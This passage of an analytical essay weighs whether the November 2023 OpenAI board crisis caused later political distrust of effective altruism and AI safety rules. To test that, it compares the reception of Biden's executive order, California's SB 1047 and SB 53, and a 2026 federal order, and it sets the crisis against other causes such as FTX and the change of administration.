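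The next best evidence is what these people wrote and said. In December 2023, VentureBeat and DailyAI articles about effective altruist influence on the government both mentioned OpenAI's board. Later references to the firing were rare. Ted Cruz mentioned in September 2024 that Tasha McCauley had left the board. But Jeffries, Ball, Casado and Krishnan did not cite the firing when they attacked SB 1047's sponsors, and Pete Hegseth did not cite it in his own attacks in 2026.

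The crisis could have made an investor distrust effective altruists even if the investor never mentioned it again. But critics from the Daily Beast to David Sacks readily brought up Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX, as did the memo that circulated in the White House in 2026. If Altman's firing had mattered as much to these critics as FTX did, they would probably have mentioned it more often.

### Biden's order and the proposals that followed

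Biden's executive order on AI is a useful comparison because he signed it 18 days before the firing and, like the later California bills, it dealt with safety testing and reporting. Quartz's *Does anyone not like Biden's new guidelines on AI?* described it as "widely applauded by the industry" and reported that 68% of Americans approved. Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* reported that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported developing standards for testing AI's safety.

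| Measure | What it asked of developers | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Tell the government about training, security and safety tests | Wide applause from industry; attacks from Cruz and others later |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Test models, publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours, undergo audits and face lawsuits | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; the legislature passed it and Newsom vetoed it |
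| SB 53, 2025 | Publish safety practices and report critical incidents within 15 days | An earlier version passed the Senate 37 to 0; Newsom signed the final bill |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release | Industry leaders and Sacks objected to an earlier plan for 90 days, and Trump weakened it |

The extent of a measure's demands on companies predicts its reception better than whether it came before or after November 2023. Comparing only Biden's order with SB 1047 might suggest that people had soured on AI safety in between, but SB 53 also came after the crisis, and it became law.

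Biden's order and SB 1047 also differed in ways unrelated to the firing. Biden could sign his order without a vote, so opponents had fewer chances to stop it. Companies had already promised the White House some of what the order asked for. SB 1047 would have added financial penalties, and it worried people who depended on open models. Because it was a state bill, companies could also argue that the federal government should act instead.

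Business groups that opposed SB 1047 could still accept federal work on AI safety. On 22 August 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Newsom to veto the bill, partly because it would "duplicate the federal efforts", which included Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute. The Chamber also said that government regulation of AI had an important role, which suggests that it did not regard all such rules as a plot.

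The crisis also does not explain the timing of the opposition to SB 1047 well. In May 2024, six months after the firing, only one California senator voted against the bill. Opposition in the Senate grew later, during months of campaigning by investors and companies. If the crisis had made senators suspicious, more of them should have opposed the bill in May.

The reception of Biden's order gives more support to the claim that the crisis was a turning point. The order's text stayed the same, but attacks on it grew, from the complaints about RAND in December 2023 to Cruz's letter in September 2024. The OpenAI crisis may have made such charges easier to believe. But Politico had also revealed RAND's role in drafting the order, and Cruz was a Republican senator writing about a Democratic president's policy weeks before an election.

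### Other causes of the distrust

The FTX scandal is a more plausible cause than the OpenAI crisis, at least for distrust of effective altruism by name. It came a year earlier, involved a proven crime, and mattered more to the movement's own members. Yet *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports that, of the 233 people in a Rethink Priorities survey who had encountered effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had first heard of it. If a fraud of several billion dollars came to mind so rarely, a dispute on a company's board was unlikely to come to mind much more often.

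Investigative reporting probably did more than the crisis did to spread the idea of a hidden network in Washington. Politico published its article on the congressional fellows before the firing, and its December article on RAND used the same sort of evidence. More people may have read these articles because of the crisis, but reporters already had the grant records and a reason to keep looking.

Commercial interests explain much of the opposition to SB 1047 and the money behind Leading the Future. They don't explain why critics so often targeted effective altruism, since a company worried about lawsuits could say so without mentioning the movement. The crisis may have contributed by making effective altruism better known among investors, though Andreessen had been attacking "doomers" since June 2023.

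Competition with China gave officials another reason to resist anything that might slow AI down. Forlini reported that the Trump administration feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown could sink the stock market. Voters seem to have found the argument about China less persuasive. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to impose safety limits and tests that would keep any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

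The change of administration in 2025 is by far the best explanation for the government's later hostility. It put Sacks in charge of AI policy and gave Republicans a political reason to dislike effective altruists, about 70% of whom lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites. Rethink Priorities described effective altruism to people who hadn't heard of it, first in the summer of 2024 and again in early 2025, after Trump had won the election. Opinions of the idea were slightly lower in the second survey, and the drop was greatest among Republicans, older people and people with less education.

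Attitudes to OpenAI also divided along party lines, but mostly after 2024. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was only one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but the gap was 12 points by 2026. If Altman's firing in November 2023 had caused this split, a larger gap should have appeared by 2024.
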